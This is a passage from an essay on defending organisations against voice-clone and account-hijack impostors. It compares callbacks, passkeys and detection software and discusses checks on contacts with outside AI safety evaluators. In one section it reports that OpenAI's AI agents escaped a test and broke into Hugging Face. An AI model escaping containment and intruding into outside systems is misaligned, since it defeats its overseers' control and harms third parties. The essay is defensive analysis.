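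| False Marco Rubio | Would | Might | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Might | A recipient has to reply to a voicemail before asking anything; software misses some clones |
| Captured messaging accounts | Would | Might | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Hackers can read old messages |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's X accounts | Would not | Would not | Might | Would not | Would not | Might | Would not | The way in is unknown; buyers may not look for a signature |
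| The SEC's X account | Would | Would not | Might | Would not | Would not | Might | Would not | X might still have allowed a reset by phone; traders may act before checking |
| Chris Coyier's X account | Would | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | |
| New Hampshire robocall | Would | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Might | Might | Voters would have to look for a notice; phone companies would have to run the software |
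| False Catherine Connolly video | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Might | Might | Viewers would have to look; platforms would have to act on the result |
| New York executive fraud | Would | Might | Would not | Might | Might | Would not | Might | A clerk may not know the chief executive; the sender addresses are unpublished; the second approver may trust the first; software misses some clones |
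| Arup | Would | Might | Would not | Might | Might | Would not | Might | As in the New York case, with the finance chief in place of the chief executive |
| Forged police requests | Might | Would not | Might | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | A small station may not answer; hackers may have got into mailboxes in ways a passkey doesn't cover |

Callbacks would have worked in 12 of the 15 cases, far more than any other check. But passkeys would have protected the experts who received the Parker emails even if they suspected nothing. Callbacks would not have helped with public posts and videos, because people who see those on social media have nobody to call.

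This result somewhat overstates how well callbacks work. Most of these impostors had no reason to take over a phone line because their targets didn't call back. If every company adopted the check, more impostors would try SIM swaps or look for staff who skip it. The results in the table also hold only if somebody makes the call. The Arup employee had early doubts but contacted head office only after paying, and most of the other targets probably had no doubts. Requiring a callback for specific actions, such as any payment to a new account, works better than relying on employees to feel suspicious.

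### A thousand urgent calls

Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 urgent calls come from impostors with cloned voices. In Müller and Choong's study, players correctly identified 61.3% of fakes from commercial products and 64.1% of genuine recordings. Staff who judged equally well would accept about four of the 10 fake calls and doubt about 355 of the 990 genuine ones.

They could refuse every call they doubted, which would take no time but leave 355 people with genuine emergencies waiting. Or they could call back only on the calls they doubted. The table below assumes that a callback takes four minutes and always reaches the right person. The software's results use the two field rates given above.

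| Method | False calls accepted | Genuine calls refused | Minutes spent on callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by ear and refuse doubtful calls | About 4 | About 355 | 0 |
| Judge by ear and call back doubtful callers | About 4 | 0 | About 1,450 |
| Use software and call back flagged callers | 1 to 2 | 0 | 70 to 75 |
| Always call back | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Always calling back takes about 43 hours more than judging by ear and checking only the doubtful calls, or 11 hours for each extra false call caught. At $100 an hour, each extra catch costs $1,100. The average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025 was about $123,000, so always calling back is worthwhile if an undetected false call causes a loss close to that.

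False calls are probably much rarer than one in 100 at most companies. If only one in 10,000 were false, catching each extra one would take about 1,100 hours, at a cost of $110,000, which is close to the average loss. Calling back about everything would then make little sense, but it would still be worthwhile for large payments, model releases and copies of model weights.

In this example, software misses only one or two false calls and takes little more than an hour of callbacks, assuming that every impostor uses a cloned voice and that the software works as well on the company's phones as it did in the experiment. Even then, more than half of its warnings would be about genuine callers, because 1% of 990 genuine calls is about 10 false alarms. Staff might start ignoring the warnings if they kept finding that the boss really had called.

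The figures for human judgement are also rough. The players knew that about half the clips were fake. Employees who expect nearly every call to be genuine would probably doubt fewer real callers and miss more impostors. Some would do better because they know the caller's voice well.

### Delay and rank

Four minutes matter little for most orders, but in an emergency the person on file may not answer. A company can prepare by listing two contacts for each outside organisation and agreeing on what happens if neither picks up. An unverified request to stop a service could, for example, take effect for an hour and then lapse unless somebody confirmed it, so an impostor could cause only an hour's disruption.

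The same approach does not work for handing over data or money, because the recipient keeps them after the hour is up. Portals ease this problem for police requests, but an unregistered officer may still send a genuine emergency request.

Senior people exempting themselves from checks is a harder problem. Impostors pick senior names because staff hesitate to question them. A chief executive who gets annoyed when a clerk calls back teaches the clerk to skip the check next time, when the caller may be an impostor. The Ferrari executive was senior and knew Vigna well, but he still felt awkward enough to apologise before asking his question.

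A company can make it easier for employees to insist on verification by taking the choice away from them. If the payment system won't accept an order until someone has recorded a callback, the clerk can blame the system. The chief executive can also ask for the check before anyone offers it. Companies should test these practices with exercises in which someone poses as an executive and asks for an exception, and should thank employees who refuse.

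### Informal contact with outside evaluators

Strict channels could do more serious damage to AI safety work, because that work depends on conversations between lab staff and outsiders. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why staff might worry about such conversations, although nobody has suggested that an impostor was involved.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

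OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details.

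Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Wang had been given this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had checked with his managers. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

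Outsiders can't settle which account is right, because OpenAI has given no specifics and the researchers are describing their own conduct. The two sides may also disagree about what the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, while the researchers say the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

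Their request concerns what an employee may share. Protecting against impostors is a separate matter of checking that a caller really works for METR, which a company can do without supervising the conversation that follows. An engineer and an evaluator could meet once, confirm each other's phone numbers and then talk as often as their confidentiality rules allow. If a company cited impersonation as its reason for routing every conversation through one office, staff would be right to suspect another motive.

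In November OpenAI announced that people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as embedded assessors with access to some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors need employees to point out what they have missed, and that none of the assessors can use OpenAI's internal Slack messaging.

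OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

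An approved list makes impersonation harder, but so would company Slack accounts, which would also let the assessors hear from more people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding can give evaluators access similar to an employee's under stronger security controls. Passkeys and company-managed computers would make an assessor's account harder to hijack without limiting whom the assessors talk to.

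Some employees will want to contact an evaluator without their employer knowing. If evaluators publish a phone number and a public key on their own websites, these employees can check whom they have reached without using the company's directory.

### Saying less in public

Giving fewer interviews would reduce the material available to impostors but do little to prevent voice cloning, because a few seconds of audio can be enough and old recordings would remain online. Most of the cases in the table would have been possible even if the public had known only the person's name and job.

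Someone who stopped speaking in public would give a careful impostor somewhat fewer pretexts, but the impostor could still find plenty in the news and in what other people write about that person's company.

The loss of accountability would be much larger. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman publicly promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The fired researchers cited that promise in their letter, and critics used it to argue that November's programme fell short. If Altman had made it only in a private meeting, the critics would have had much less to hold him to, and the company could have said the programme was all it had planned.

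When a lab's leaders regularly explain their decisions in public, journalists and customers can compare a false announcement with what those leaders have said before. This won't expose a careful fake, but it makes a sudden reversal look odd enough to check.

Fixing the checks is far less of a burden. In the example above, calling back about all 1,000 urgent calls takes 67 hours of staff time across the whole company, and it also works against impostors who haven't used public interviews. Leaders can still keep some details private with almost no loss to the public, such as a chief executive's mobile number, which assistant approves her meetings and when she will be on a plane and unable to answer a callback. A researcher who faces threats or harassment may have good reasons to go further and avoid public appearances, but a company shouldn't ask its safety staff to keep quiet because its accounts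 department doesn't verify requests by phone.
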